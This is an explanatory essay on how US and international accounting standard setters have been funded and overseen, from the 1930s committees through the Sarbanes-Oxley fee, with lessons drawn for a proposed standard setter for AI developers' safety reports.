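# How accounting standard setters are funded and overseen to keep them independent, and what this offers an AI reporting standard setter

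## What a standard setter does and how its independence can be lost

An accounting standard setter writes the rules companies follow when they report their profits, assets and debts. In the United States, a private organization called the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) writes them. Most other countries take their rules from the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), which is also private and belongs to the non-profit IFRS Foundation. According to the IFRS Foundation's *Working in the Public Interest*, a paper from about 2015, the law in 116 jurisdictions required companies to use the IASB's standards.

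Private boards write rules that carry the force of law, and for much of their history the companies and audit firms affected by those rules have funded them. Reformers have tried placing trustees between the funders and the board, replacing donations with a compulsory fee, having a government regulator formally recognize the board and, for the IASB, having a group of public authorities monitor the trustees. Anyone who wants AI developers to publish comparable reports on the dangers of their models faces the same problem, because someone has to fund the people who write the rules for those reports.

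### Who prepares, audits and uses financial statements

A company's managers prepare its financial statements. The company pays an outside audit firm to examine them and give an opinion on whether they follow the accepted rules. Investors and lenders use the statements to decide whether to buy or sell shares or extend credit. The IFRS Foundation points out that many ordinary people invest through pension and mutual funds, and argues that even those who never open an annual report benefit from financial statements they can trust.

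Managers know far more about a business than the people whose money they are spending. Common accounting rules narrow that gap, and they matter because profit depends on judgments about when to count revenue and costs. Suppose a software company pays its sales staff $30 million in commissions to win three-year contracts. The contracts bring in $100 million a year, and the company's other costs are $80 million a year. If it spreads the commissions over the three years, it reports a profit of $10 million each year. If it counts them all at once, it reports a loss of $10 million in the first year and a profit of $20 million in each of the next two. The cash and the three-year profit are the same under both methods, but an investor comparing two such companies, one using each method, would think one was healthy and the other was failing.

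Managers care which accounting method the rules prescribe because their pay and reputations often depend on reported profit. Chief executives also want rules that help them avoid volatility, the accounting historian Stephen Zeff explains in Corridor Business Journal's *Expert to discuss how politics sway accounting standards*. *Political Lobbying on Accounting Standards* (Zeff, 2025) describes 35 cases since the 1940s in which lobbyists, mostly companies, trade associations or governments, pressed a standard setter not to issue a proposed rule, usually with explicit or implied threats. These cases show that the pressure is old and recurs in more than one country, but not how often standard setters work without it, because the collection includes only disputes.

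Much of the influence is less visible than that. *Thin Political Markets* (Ramanna 2015) describes how the US rule on goodwill changed. Goodwill is the amount a buyer pays for a company above the value of that company's assets less its debts. Under the older rule, a buyer that paid $100 million for goodwill and expected it to bring ten years of benefit recorded an expense of $10 million a year. At a FASB meeting in May 2000, representatives of the investment banks Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley suggested that companies record an expense only when their managers estimated that the goodwill had lost value. The audit firms there agreed. Cisco, a frequent buyer of other companies, and several allies argued for much the same at a second meeting in September, and in 2001 FASB adopted rules largely similar to these proposals.

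Ramanna explains that perhaps five to fifty people in the world are truly expert on any one accounting question, and they are usually the people with the most money at stake. Nobody with equal knowledge argues the other side. Funding reform cannot remove this difficulty, because a board still needs to learn from the same people it must be able to refuse.

Audit firms have interests of their own. In Corporate Crime Reporter's *Corporate Accounting System Has Been Captured by Special Interests New Book Charges*, Ramanna argues that large firms lobby for check-the-box rules because such rules lower their legal liability. In the goodwill case, however, the firms backed a rule that rests on managers' estimates. Ramanna explains that a separate auditing rule largely shielded them from liability for such estimates if they followed a set protocol. The IFRS Foundation says the firms' main interest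 aligns with the public's, since both want clear and auditable standards. The Foundation was defending its own donors, but its argument has some merit. The interests of auditors and investors differ mainly when the more informative number is also harder to defend in court.

### Setting standards, checking compliance and enforcing

A standard setter writes rules but does not check or enforce compliance with them. In the United States, FASB decides how a company must account for goodwill, and the company's audit firm checks whether it did so. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit regulator that Congress created in 2002, inspects and disciplines the audit firms. The PCAOB also writes auditing standards, according to the Center for Audit Quality (2021), an audit industry body, so it combines jobs that different organizations do in accounting. The Securities and Exchange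 Commission (SEC), a federal agency, can take action against the company.

FASB's standards are binding because the SEC recognizes them. Federal law gives the SEC the power to prescribe accounting methods for issuers, the companies that sell securities to the public. Since 1973, the SEC has relied on FASB to write those standards. In a policy statement, the SEC (2003) found that FASB and its parent, the Financial Accounting Foundation (FAF), met the criteria in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It therefore recognized FASB's standards as "generally accepted", and issuers must follow them unless the SEC directs otherwise. By contrast, the IASB's standards become law only where national authorities or the European Union choose to adopt them.

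A misleading number in a company's accounts may come from a weak rule, a careless auditor or a lack of enforcement, and outsiders often cannot tell which. Ramanna and a co-author examined companies that very probably should have recorded a loss on goodwill, and found that only 31% did. The fault may lie with the rule rather than the auditors, because when a standard setter writes a rule that relies on a manager's own forecast, auditors have little to check that forecast against.

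### Independence and accountability

A standard setter is independent if it is free to reach conclusions that its funders or overseers dislike, though an independent board can still write bad rules. Independence is visible only in a conflict, because when funders welcome everything a board issues, its output looks the same whether it is independent or obedient.

Accountability is the duty to answer for the use of power. An accountable board explains its decisions, shows that it followed its procedures and listened to the people affected, and faces questions when it neglects part of its job. The IASB, for example, meets in public, posts the comment letters it receives and publishes its reasons with each standard. A committee of the IFRS Foundation's trustees reviews the whole procedure before the board issues a standard, but the trustees may not influence its content.

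Questions about how a board works can turn into instructions about what it should decide. In its 2003 statement, the SEC wrote that FASB "must use independent judgment in setting standards" and that the SEC does not dictate the outcome of projects. It added the condition that FASB's conclusions must help protect investors, and the SEC judges whether they do.

*Standard setters and sovereignty*, an article on the disputes of the financial crisis, reports the view that political pressure on FASB and the IASB is proper oversight and supplies checks and balances. This is partly right, since voters chose neither board, but it is a weaker defense of the threats that Zeff describes. Legislators who change an accounting rule by an open vote take responsibility for the result, whereas if they threaten the board until it changes the rule itself, the board appears responsible for a decision it did not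 freely make.

### Five points of leverage

Outsiders can put pressure on a standard setter through five powers: funding it, deciding its budget, appointing its members, overriding its standards, and withdrawing its authority. Suppose a standard setter proposes that every company record sales commissions as an expense immediately, which would force the invented software company to report its $10 million loss. The company and its competitors want to stop the rule.

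If a board depends on donations, donors can put pressure on it just by hinting that they may not renew theirs. *Criteria for an Independent Accounting Standard Setter* (Street, 2011) reported that international accounting firms would supply 26% of the IFRS Foundation's projected revenue for 2011, and direct contributions from US companies another 8%. The Foundation's trustees later described the concern about the audit firms' money as one of perception rather than reality. Evidence either way is hard to find, because a board that softened a proposal to keep a donor would be unlikely to record the reason.

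A compulsory charge removes that threat, but someone still decides how much the board may spend. The software companies could urge that person to cut the budget on the grounds of saving money. The board would then lose the staff it needs to research and defend the commission rule, and the project would stall without anyone having openly opposed it. The SEC has less control of this kind over FASB, whose budget it reviews each year, than over the PCAOB, whose budget it must approve.

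Influencing appointments takes the companies longer. They wait until two supporters of the rule reach the end of their terms, then lobby for successors who have spent their careers in software finance. The FAF appoints FASB's members, and in August 2026 it named Hillary Salo as the next chair, starting in July 2027 (Cohn, 2026, *Hillary Salo named next FASB chair*). The SEC expects advance notice of appointments and a chance to give its views. A member's background seems to matter even when the member has made no deal with the industry. Ramanna finds that FASB members generally propose rules consistent with the interests of the industries they came from. They may sincerely believe in those rules, and such beliefs are harder to screen for than shareholdings.

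If the board issues the rule anyway, a legislature can pass a law against it, or the regulator can tell companies to ignore it. Often the threat of this is enough to make the board back down. In 1993 FASB proposed that companies record an expense for the stock options they gave employees. The Senate passed a nearly unanimous resolution urging it to stop, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Richard C. Adkerson Gallery on the SEC Role in Accounting Standards Setting*, and the SEC's chairman, Arthur Levitt, who had supported the board, advised it not to jeopardize its future. In 1995 FASB settled for requiring disclosure, and it did not require companies to record the expense until 2004. Levitt has called his advice "the biggest mistake I made", the business magazine CFO reported. In 2003 the SEC said it had rarely refused to accept a FASB standard, but those refusals don't include cases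 in which the board gave way first.

The regulator can also threaten the board itself. In the commission dispute, it might announce a review of whether the board still deserves recognition, or recognize a rival with a friendlier view of commissions. The SEC kept both options open in 2003. It reserved the right to revise its statement whenever it thought this necessary or appropriate, and noted that the law lets it recognize more than one private body or write the rules itself. Each jurisdiction that uses the IASB's standards has some of this power over the IASB, because it can decline a new standard. The IFRS Foundation describes this freedom as a safeguard of sovereignty. It also acknowledges that the IASB is fully aware that it risks refusal if it neglects its constituents' views.

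In 2008 the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents large investors, drew up a partly overlapping list of seven conditions that international standards and the body setting them would have to meet before they replaced the American ones. The conditions included secure funding that did not depend on voluntary contributions from those subject to the standards, a full-time and unbiased board, and protection from override by governments. Street assessed the IASB against the list and found reasons to doubt that it met these three conditions.

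### How a new payer becomes a new master

The Council wants both secure funding and protection from governments, but these aims conflict. A private body cannot tax anyone, so it needs a legislature to create a compulsory charge to replace donations, and legislators will usually want a public agency to oversee the amount. That agency gains a power over the budget that no single donor had. When the board relied on donations, each software company could withhold its share, but the board could hope that others would make up the loss. Once all the funding depends on one agency, the companies can concentrate their pressure there.

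FASB's accounting support fee, the compulsory yearly charge created by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, fits this pattern. The Act also makes funding through the fee a condition of recognition. The fee gave the SEC a yearly review of FASB's budget, but the SEC's other sources of influence are older. According to the SEC's own account in 2003, it had accepted FASB's standards since 1973 except where it decided otherwise, and the FAF had consulted it in 1996 on the choice of new trustees. The SEC also kept its power to set accounting rules itself under the Act. In December 2025, Kurt Hohl, chief accountant of the SEC, encouraged FASB to strengthen its analysis of costs and benefits. His advice may well have been sound, and his statement had no legal force, but it came from an agency with some influence at four of the five points of leverage.

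An overseer can also come under pressure. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court overturned a 90-year-old decision that had let Congress stop the president from dismissing members of certain independent agencies at will, as reported in CBS News' *Supreme Court expands presidential firing power, overturning 90-year-old ruling*. If a standard setter answers to an agency that loses this protection, a company that fails to persuade the agency can lobby the White House instead. Dividing oversight powers among several bodies is a partial remedy. The IFRS Foundation's Monitoring Board, the group of public authorities that approves the foundation's trustees, includes regulators from several jurisdictions, so no one government controls it. The drawback is that more parties have to agree before anything changes.

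### The same question for AI safety reports

A frontier developer, or lab, is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. In a safety report, the developer describes a model's risks, the tests it ran and the safeguards it put in place. The proposed AI reporting standard setter would decide what these reports must contain. Suppose it proposed that developers disclose every test in which a model got around its safeguards. Some models would immediately look worse, just as the commission rule turns a profit into a loss, and their developers would have similar reasons to resist. They would also be better able to resist. If five developers paid equal shares, one withdrawal would cost the body a fifth of its income, whereas FASB's fee is spread across thousands of issuers. Many of the people who best understand the tests work for the developers, so the body would depend on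 them for knowledge as well as money. A compulsory charge would end the threat of withdrawal, but it would give whichever agency controlled the amount influence over the body.

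## US accounting standards from 1938 to 2001, when firms and companies paid by choice

The SEC has had the power to write accounting rules since Congress created it in 1934, but it has mostly left this to private bodies. Until 2002 those bodies relied on voluntary contributions from audit firms, and later companies, and on sales of their publications.

### An invitation to the accounting profession

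The first SEC commissioners soon got bogged down in accounting questions as they reviewed companies' filings, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Disclosure or Correction?*. Accountants wanted to answer those questions themselves. In the 1920s George O. May, senior partner of the audit firm Price, Waterhouse & Co., feared a government takeover of accounting and took steps to prevent it, according to *Evolution of U.S. Regulation and the Standard-Setting Process for Financial Reporting* (Zeff, 2021). In 1932 May and the senior partners of the other largest firms proposed five broad accounting principles to the New York Stock Exchange. Blough (1967), who had been the SEC's first chief accountant, called their published correspondence with the exchange "the first milestone" in the development of accounting principles.

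In 1937 Carman Blough told the profession to develop more uniform methods, or the SEC would do it for them. In 1938 the SEC announced in Accounting Series Release 4 that it would presume financial statements were misleading if they rested on principles without "substantial authoritative support", a phrase it left undefined. The SEC Historical Society's *The Partnership is Encouraged* describes the release as virtually inviting accountants to get more involved. Their professional body, the American Institute of Accountants (later the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, or AICPA), enlarged its Committee on Accounting Procedure and gave it the job of issuing pronouncements.

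The arrangement was convenient for the SEC. Leonard Savoie, an AICPA executive who oversaw the committee's successor, wrote in 1974 that the SEC could keep a small accounting staff, use the private body's experts and let that body take almost all the criticism. The SEC also kept a veto. In the 1950s a committee member tried to persuade the committee to let companies revalue their assets upward, but he had to drop the idea when the SEC's chief accountant signaled his disapproval.

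### A committee of audit firm partners

The committee had 21 members, all certified public accountants. *The Work of the Special Committee on Research Program* (Zeff, 2001) reports that every major audit firm had a seat and that two to four members were academics. The Institute never appointed anyone from industry, and its leaders regarded accountants who took jobs with companies as having "left the profession".

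Members volunteered while keeping their ordinary jobs, so the audit firms supported the work mainly with their partners' time. The Institute supplied a small research staff, which also served many of its other committees. A partner could vote on a rule that would change the profit of a client he audited.

Between 1939 and 1957 the committee issued 48 bulletins, eight of them on terminology. The bulletins were not binding, though the SEC's staff tended to enforce them. The committee's great weakness was its reluctance to rule out any method that companies already used. The large firms disagreed about whether it should try. Arthur Andersen & Co. wanted all companies to account for the same transaction in the same way, while Price Waterhouse and Haskins & Sells thought managers should choose the method that suited their circumstances. All three firms sat on the committee, so it could agree only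 on easy questions.

Andersen's managing partner, Leonard Spacek, made the quarrel public by accusing the committee of yielding to industry pressure on an important principle without public discussion. The Institute's six-week inquiry found no improper influence. The Institute's leaders then asked its governing council to expel Spacek, but the council declined. An inquiry that short, run by the accused organization, is weak evidence that Spacek was wrong, but he doesn't seem to have proved his charge either. Outsiders couldn't settle the matter because the committee debated in private.

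In October 1957 the Institute's incoming president, Alvin Jennings, proposed a full-time research organization, with industry and the profession sharing the cost. He persuaded Spacek to join the committee that would work out the details. The committee decided that the profession alone should pay, which kept companies' money out but left the standard setter dependent on the auditors. It also rejected public hearings and told outsiders to send written comments. It named the new body a "board" after one member objected to "commission" because the word sounded governmental and businessmen were already complaining that the Institute acted like a regulator whose decisions could not be appealed.

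### The Accounting Principles Board and the investment credit

The Accounting Principles Board replaced the old committee in 1959. It began with 18 part-time members, who needed a two-thirds majority to issue an opinion. The eight largest audit firms, known as the Big Eight, each had a seat, so they could block any opinion by voting together. Companies and universities were also represented, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Accounting Principles Board*, but audit firm partners still dominated.

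The plan was to do research first, agree on basic principles and then derive rules from them. But when researchers produced a set of broad principles in 1962, the board found them "too radically different" from existing practice to accept. After three years without results, it turned to specific problems, as the old committee had done.

One of these was the investment tax credit, which Congress created in 1962. A company that bought new equipment could subtract part of the price from its tax bill. Suppose a company bought a machine that would last ten years and received a credit of $1 million. It could report $1 million more in profit that year, or it could spread the saving over the machine's life and report $100,000 more each year. The board ruled that companies should spread the saving. In early 1963 the SEC refused to support the ruling and let companies use either method, and in 1964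 the board gave in and accepted both. *SEC preempts the Accounting Principles Board in 1965* (Zeff, 2007) lists the SEC's refusal among the board's early failures.

The board tried again in 1967 and in 1971, and Zeff counts the 1971 attempt as its third defeat on the same question. That year Congress restored the credit after a suspension and barred standard setters and the SEC from requiring a single way of accounting for it.

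The investment credit was the most embarrassing of the board's several setbacks. The SEC overruled the board on a tax question in 1965, and in 1969 the SEC's chief accountant had the board issue a nonbinding statement on inflation instead of the opinion it had planned. In 1970 the board's opinions on mergers and goodwill ended a bitter debate and added to the pressure to replace the board.

Charles Horngren, an accounting professor who served on the board for five years, thought its critics blamed the wrong people. He compared the SEC to top management and the board to lower management, which worked hard for no salary and then took the blame for timidity when it had "no assurance of support from the SEC". John Burton, the SEC's chief accountant, replied that the relationship was a partnership. Zeff suggests that Burton may have been thinking of FASB, which was then new. The investment credit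 dispute supports Horngren's view, because the board did take a position and the SEC and Congress overrode it. More money or more independent members might have improved the board's opinions, but would not have stopped a regulator or a legislature from overriding them.

The Big Eight's dominance was a separate problem. Until the mid-1960s, the Institute's policy was to fill the firms' seats only with managing partners, the people most responsible for keeping clients. Even if they all voted honestly, outsiders could not tell whether a vote reflected a partner's professional judgment or his firm's commercial interest.

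### The Wheat report

In 1971 the AICPA asked a study group under Francis Wheat, a former SEC commissioner, to recommend how to set accounting principles. The group concluded in its 1972 report that a standard setter had to be independent of government, business and the AICPA itself.

The group considered handing the job to the government but rejected the idea. The Financial Accounting Foundation and FASB's *Statement of Position* (1976) gives the group's reasons. Government agencies might be more susceptible to political pressure from private interest groups, and those that had become involved in accounting had too often been inflexible and unresponsive to investors. Leading accountants would probably stop contributing their time, and practitioners might become little more than advocates for their clients. The SEC would also have to extend its powers to companies it did not regulate, or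 the country might end up with two sets of standards.

The group also opposed a compromise in which a private board would draft rules and the SEC would formally adopt them. It expected the SEC to change the drafts after a second round of comments, so that able people would see their work as less important and lose interest. This argument has some force, but it was convenient for accountants, who would keep control of the rules. The fear of political pressure was also a poor reason to prefer a private board, since Congress had just blocked a private board's rule on the investment credit.

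The group recommended replacing the part-time board with three bodies. FASB, with seven full-time, salaried members, would write the standards. A separate foundation, the FAF, would appoint FASB's members and raise the money. An advisory council would comment on FASB's agenda and projects. FASB's members had to cut their financial ties with their former employers, so a partner who joined could no longer gain from pleasing his old firm's clients.

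The trustees of the FAF raised money from donors for the board. In testimony printed in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Are Current Financial Accounting Standards Protecting Investors?* (2002), FASB's chairman, Edmund Jenkins, said that board members could not take part in fundraising and that trustees could not take part in decisions about standards. A company that disliked a proposed rule could complain to a trustee who had asked it for money, but that trustee had no vote on the rule.

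The trustees who raised the donations also voted on who sat on the board. Members could serve two five-year terms, and the trustees decided whether to reappoint them. An unhappy donor could therefore still affect a board member, though more slowly and with less certainty than when the donor was the member's own partner.

### Release 150 and Arthur Andersen's challenge

FASB began work in 1973 with no power to make anyone follow its standards. The AICPA supplied part of this power in March, before FASB had issued anything, through Rule 203 of its ethics code. The rule barred auditors from stating that a company's accounts followed generally accepted accounting principles if the accounts departed from an official standard. The only exception was for unusual circumstances in which following the standard would make the accounts misleading.

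On December 20, 1973, the SEC finally specified in Accounting Series Release 150 that principles in FASB's pronouncements had "substantial authoritative support" and that principles contrary to them did not. The SEC kept its power to issue its own rules and to decide individual cases differently. Zeff calls the release the first time the SEC had officially expressed support for the private standard setter, 35 years after it first relied on one.

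On June 15, 1976, Arthur Andersen petitioned the SEC to revoke Release 150. It also asked the SEC to either define "substantial authoritative support" or revoke the 1938 release that had introduced the phrase. In July the firm sued the SEC in a federal court in Illinois, arguing that Release 150 was really a rule and that the SEC had broken the Administrative Procedure Act, which generally requires an agency to publish a proposed rule and invite comments. The firm also argued that the release prevented auditors from using their own judgment about whether a company's accounts were fair.

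In August the Financial Accounting Foundation and FASB replied that Release 150 was a statement of policy. They said the SEC had not delegated any of its authority and could still reject any FASB standard. As for judgment, they said auditors' own ethics code already required them to follow FASB's standards, and the exception for misleading accounts applied under the release too. The answer about judgment is stronger. The first answer depends on a fine distinction, because an issuer that ignored a FASB standard could expect the SEC to presume that its accounts were misleading, whatever the SEC called the policy.

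In the reply, FASB also predicted that if Andersen won, it would shrink from a recognized standard setter to "an advisory group with diminishing prospects for survival and support". Good people would refuse to join, and financial support would decline over time and "in some quarters would probably disappear entirely". FASB had reason to exaggerate because its survival was at stake, but its reasoning is sound. Companies and audit firms chose to fund FASB because its standards counted, and the standards counted because the SEC recognized them. The SEC could therefore have caused the donations to stop by withdrawing that recognition.

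Andersen did not get its way, and Release 150 remained the SEC's policy until 2003, when the SEC updated it and recognized FASB under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The SEC could still disagree with FASB under the release, and in 1978 it rejected FASB's treatment of oil and gas companies' exploration costs.

### Who gave, and how much

FASB's income came mainly from publications and donations. Jenkins told the House committee that in 2000 it received $14 million from selling and licensing its publications and $6 million from donations the trustees had raised. Cheney's *No more donations* gives a breakdown for the next two years, the last in which FASB accepted donations.

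| Source of income | 2001 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Publications | $14.7 million | $13.6 million |
| All donations | $6.6 million | $5.3 million |
| of which the largest audit firms | $3.5 million | $2.5 million |
| of which industry and banks | about $2.0 million | $2.1 million |

In 2001 publications brought in 69% of the combined income from publications and donations. The five largest audit firms gave about 17%, which was more than half the donations, and industry and banks gave just under 10%. The rest came from the AICPA, which gave $2 for each of its members, and from investment firms and other supporters.

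Donations fell by a fifth in 2002. Arthur Andersen collapsed that year, and the big firms traditionally gave equal amounts, so its share would have been about $700,000. The four surviving firms also gave less, around $625,000 each if they kept to the custom. The AICPA gave nothing, saying that FASB had enough in reserve and that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act discouraged contributions from the profession. The FAF had to take $3.75 million from its reserves that year. Because a compulsory fee was already on its way, 2002 is a poor guide to how donors would normally have behaved, but it does show that donations could fall quickly for reasons unrelated to any accounting standard.

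Investors gave very little. Jenkins said the trustees asked a broad range of people for money, including those who use financial reports, but almost none of the contributions came from users, according to Accounting Today. Investors benefit from good standards whether or not they pay for them, so they have little reason to give. Audit firms and large companies have more reason, because the rules affect their costs directly and their rivals are giving too. A standard setter that relies on donations will therefore tend to get them from the people it regulates, even if its trustees try hard to find other donors.

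Voluntary funding still had a considerable advantage, which was that it gave no government agency power over FASB's budget. Jenkins began his testimony by pointing out that FASB was not part of the federal government and received no federal money. He also cautioned Congress against laws "mandating particular actions", as reported in *FASB head warns Congress on too much interference*.

Donations were also a sign of consent. In 1976, when FASB needed to justify its authority, it pointed to the continuing support of its sponsors, which represented accountants, financial analysts, corporate finance executives and accounting professors. A board funded by a compulsory fee could not have used this argument, since people have to pay it whether or not they approve of the board.

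FASB's income also came from many sources, so if a big audit firm had withdrawn its gift in 2001, FASB would have lost only about 3% of its income, which it could easily have borne. Income from publications was even safer, because accountants have to buy the rules they work with even if they hate them. Jenkins told CFO magazine that funding was "really a nonissue", since it came through the trustees and had no effect on the board's decisions, though he said he could understand the perception.

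He may have been right about the decisions, but his defense is weakened by the fact that the big firms had similar interests on some questions and could have withdrawn together. FASB would then have lost a sixth of its income, a serious but survivable loss. Donors who wanted to defeat FASB also had more effective means than withdrawing money. In the stock option fight, companies and audit firms, which gave most of the donations, had the Senate on their side and fought the board "tooth and nail", according to a summary in the Congressional Record's *Statements on Introduced Bills and Joint Resolutions* (2002).

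### The 1996 agreement on trustees

The FAF's sponsors nominated most of its trustees, and those sponsors included the donors' own organizations, such as the AICPA and the Financial Executives Institute, which represented corporate finance officers. Zeff records that the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, tried to gain control of FASB itself in 1988 and to slow it down in 1990.

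After the stock option fight, Arthur Levitt, the SEC's chairman, decided that FASB needed protection from industry. He wanted to start by having more of the FAF's trustees come from outside the groups with a stake in the standards. In July 1996 the FAF agreed to change the makeup of its board and announced three new at-large trustees, meaning ones no sponsor had nominated. It chose them in consultation with the SEC.

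Accounts of the agreement differ. The FAF's annual report for 1996, which the SEC later quoted, says the foundation "agreed" to the change in consultation with Levitt. The SEC's own report for the year says the aim was greater representation for people without a "special interest" in the outcome of standard setting. Zeff writes that Levitt dictated the changes. Levitt had more bargaining power because FASB's authority still depended on Release 150, which the SEC could revise, so the foundation may have had little choice even if it consulted freely with him.

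Levitt had gained some independent trustees and a precedent for consulting the SEC about appointments, but the sponsors kept control of the FAF. In February 2002 it had 16 trustees, 11 of them nominated by the sponsors. The other five were at large, but the sitting trustees chose them, so the sponsors' nominees had enough votes to decide who they would be.

Levitt had also weakened the best argument for voluntary funding, since he had influenced the choice of FASB's overseers even though he had no say over its budget. He did this to protect FASB, but an SEC chairman who sided with the companies could have used the same influence against it.

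### Enron asks what a donation would bring

The IASB, which began work in 2001, also needed donations. Early that year Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve who led the IASB's trustees, telephoned Kenneth Lay, the chairman of the energy company Enron, and asked for $100,000 a year for five years.

Lay passed the request to Richard Causey, Enron's chief accounting officer, who asked the company's auditor, Arthur Andersen, about it. On February 23, 2001, David Duncan, the Andersen partner who handled the Enron account, e-mailed several colleagues for advice. Duncan wrote that Causey was inclined to give because Enron wanted more "exposure and influence in rulemaking broadly". Causey wanted to know whether a commitment would "add any formal or informal access to this process", such as opportunities to meet the trustees. The full e-mail is in the Congressional Record.

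According to the opening of the e-mail, Duncan had recently asked Enron to consider giving money to FASB's foundation as well, at the request of Steve Samek, a colleague at Andersen. Andersen was thus a donor to the American standard setter, a fundraiser for it and the auditor of a company it was asking to give. An auditor is supposed to be able to tell a client that a rule forbids what the client wants to do, which is harder after asking that client to help pay for the people who write the rules.

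Enron collapsed at the end of 2001, after admitting it had overstated its profits for several years. The e-mail became public on February 13, 2002, during a Senate investigation. The Los Angeles Times' *Enron Plan Sought to Shift Blame* reported that Senator Carl Levin said "no one was mincing any words here" but did not criticize Volcker. The newspaper added that such requests were common and that other companies had received them.

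Levin said Enron appeared to have pledged the $500,000 but never paid it. Tom Seidenstein, an official at the international board's foundation, gave The Wall Street Journal a similar account, in a story that Coyle reposted to a mailing list. Seidenstein recalled a letter suggesting that Enron would be "delighted to contribute", but the company never followed through. None of these reports describes anyone offering Enron access in return for its money, or Enron receiving access. But the e-mail does establish that a large company and its auditor thought it natural to ask about meeting the trustees, who were supposed to keep donors away from the board.

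The day after the e-mail came out, Volcker and David Tweedie, the chairman of the international board, testified before the Senate Banking Committee about the accounting questions Enron had raised (IAS Plus, *Tweedie and Volcker testify to US Congress*, 2002). Jenkins answered questions in the House the same day. By then, Congress was considering replacing FASB's donations with a fee.

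## The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and the compulsory fee for FASB

Enron had kept debts out of its accounts partly by breaking the rules and partly by using gaps that FASB had spent years trying to close. In June 2002 the telephone company WorldCom disclosed that it had recorded $3.8 billion of ordinary operating costs as investments. WorldCom had broken a clear rule, so better funding for FASB would not have stopped it. But this second scandal overcame the remaining resistance in Congress to a broad reform bill, and President George W. Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on July 30.

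Most of the Act deals with auditors and company executives, but two sections concern the accounting standard setter. Section 108 lists the conditions for recognition, and Section 109 creates the fee. Congress wrote into the law that the fee is to provide "an independent, stable source of funding" (U.S. Code, *Accounting standards* and the section that follows).

Donations left FASB open to influence from donors, and they could fall quickly, as they did that year. Audit firms had supplied more than half of them, and the e-mail about Enron's planned gift had just made public what the company hoped to get in return. Donations had brought in less than a third of FASB's income and publications the rest, but Congress let the fee cover the whole budget instead of replacing only the donations.

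### The Section 108 criteria

Under Section 108, as the SEC summarized it in 2003, the SEC may recognize the standards of a body that:

- is a private organization;
- has a board of trustees serving the public interest, most of whom have no association with a registered audit firm and had none in the two years before they joined;
- gets its funding through Section 109;
- has procedures for promptly considering, by majority vote, the changes that new accounting issues and business practices make necessary;
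- considers, when it adopts standards, the need to keep them current and how far convergence with international standards would serve the public and investors.

The SEC must also find that the body can help the SEC do its job, because the body can at least improve financial reporting and investor protection.

The two-year rule is fairly loose. The FAF had 16 trustees in early 2002, so nine would have had to be free of ties to audit firms, and the other seven could have been serving partners. The rule doesn't restrict company executives, so a board made up entirely of chief financial officers could satisfy it if the SEC accepted that they served the public interest. Congress was reacting to Arthur Andersen, but companies had also fought FASB over stock options. The rule covers only the trustees, and the Act's conditions don't include the older requirement that FASB's own members cut their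 ties with former employers.

The last two conditions give the SEC grounds to complain that FASB is too slow or out of step with other countries, and have little to do with independence. A body that meets every condition still has no right to recognition, because the SEC "may" grant it but does not have to. Section 108 also leaves the SEC's own power to set accounting standards unchanged.

### The policy statement of April 2003

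On August 16, 2002, Robert Herz, FASB's chairman, and Manuel Johnson, the FAF's chairman, wrote to the SEC asking that FASB continue as the designated private standard setter. The SEC agreed on April 25, 2003.

The SEC does not seem to have examined the trustees very closely. It wrote that it had "been informed" that most of them met the two-year rule, and it based its belief that the FAF served the public interest on its "past relationship" with the foundation. This may have been reasonable, because the SEC knew the FAF well after 30 years of working together, but it would be a poor test for a new organization with no record.

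One condition for SEC recognition was that a body already be funded through Section 109, but Section 109 funds only recognized bodies. The SEC therefore recognized FASB "in anticipation of" the fee, so that FASB could start arranging its collection.

The rest of the statement sets out what the SEC expected in return, much of which goes beyond Section 108. The Act has no provision on consulting the SEC about appointments, but the SEC asked for timely notice and discussion whenever the FAF intends to appoint a FASB member or a new trustee. The FAF makes the final choice but should consider the SEC's views. The SEC justified this by its duty to make findings about the standard setter, and cited the 1996 change of trustees as a precedent. An SEC chairman can therefore comment on candidates for FASB and for the trustees who choose its members.

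The SEC also expected some influence over FASB's agenda. Its staff would refer accounting problems to FASB, which should deal with them "in a timely manner". If FASB decided not to take up a problem, or could not solve it within a time acceptable to the SEC, it should promptly notify the SEC, suggest a solution and help protect investors from misleading accounts in the meantime. In the earlier software company example, the SEC could ask FASB to look at sales commissions by a certain date but could not tell it whether to spread them over three years. FASB may decline a request, but it must explain why to the SEC, which can write the rule itself.

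The line between agenda and content is not always clear. The SEC told FASB to consider moving toward principles-based standards whenever reasonable. These state an aim and leave more to judgment than rules-based standards, which give detailed tests. In Section 108, Congress had ordered the SEC to study this approach and report by the end of July 2003, and the SEC was already encouraging FASB to adopt it three months before the report was due. FASB could still decide what each standard required, but the SEC had expressed a preference for one kind of standard.

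In a section devoted to FASB's independence, the SEC wrote that FASB "should not be constrained in its exploration and discussion of issues" because standards need to be free from bias and have the greatest possible credibility with businesses and investors. The SEC also said its past refusals were rare partly because it supported FASB's independence. FASB could usefully quote these statements in a dispute, but they don't commit the SEC to any procedure or limit its powers.

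The SEC promised to monitor whether the FAF and FASB kept meeting the criteria in the Act and the expectations in its statement, and to revise the statement if they did not. It added that the statement was not a rule that requires public notice and comment. The SEC can therefore change the terms of recognition without first asking investors, who might be FASB's best defenders. Arthur Andersen had attacked Release 150 over the same lack of notice and comment in 1976.

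### Section 109, clause by clause

Section 109 pays for two bodies, FASB and the PCAOB, but treats them differently.

| | PCAOB | FASB |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the budget | The PCAOB | The FAF's trustees |
| The SEC's power over the budget | Approval | None stated |
| The SEC's power over the fee | Approval | Review |
| What the fee may cover | The budget, less fees from audit firms | The whole budget |
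| Who pays | Issuers and, since a 2010 amendment, brokers and dealers | Issuers |

Each body must adopt its budget through its own procedures at least a month before the year begins. Under the U.S. Code, the PCAOB's budget "shall be subject to approval by the Commission", and the PCAOB may set its fee only "with the approval of the Commission". The provisions on FASB contain neither phrase. They make its fee "subject to review by the Commission", but the law does not define review or specify what happens if the SEC objects.

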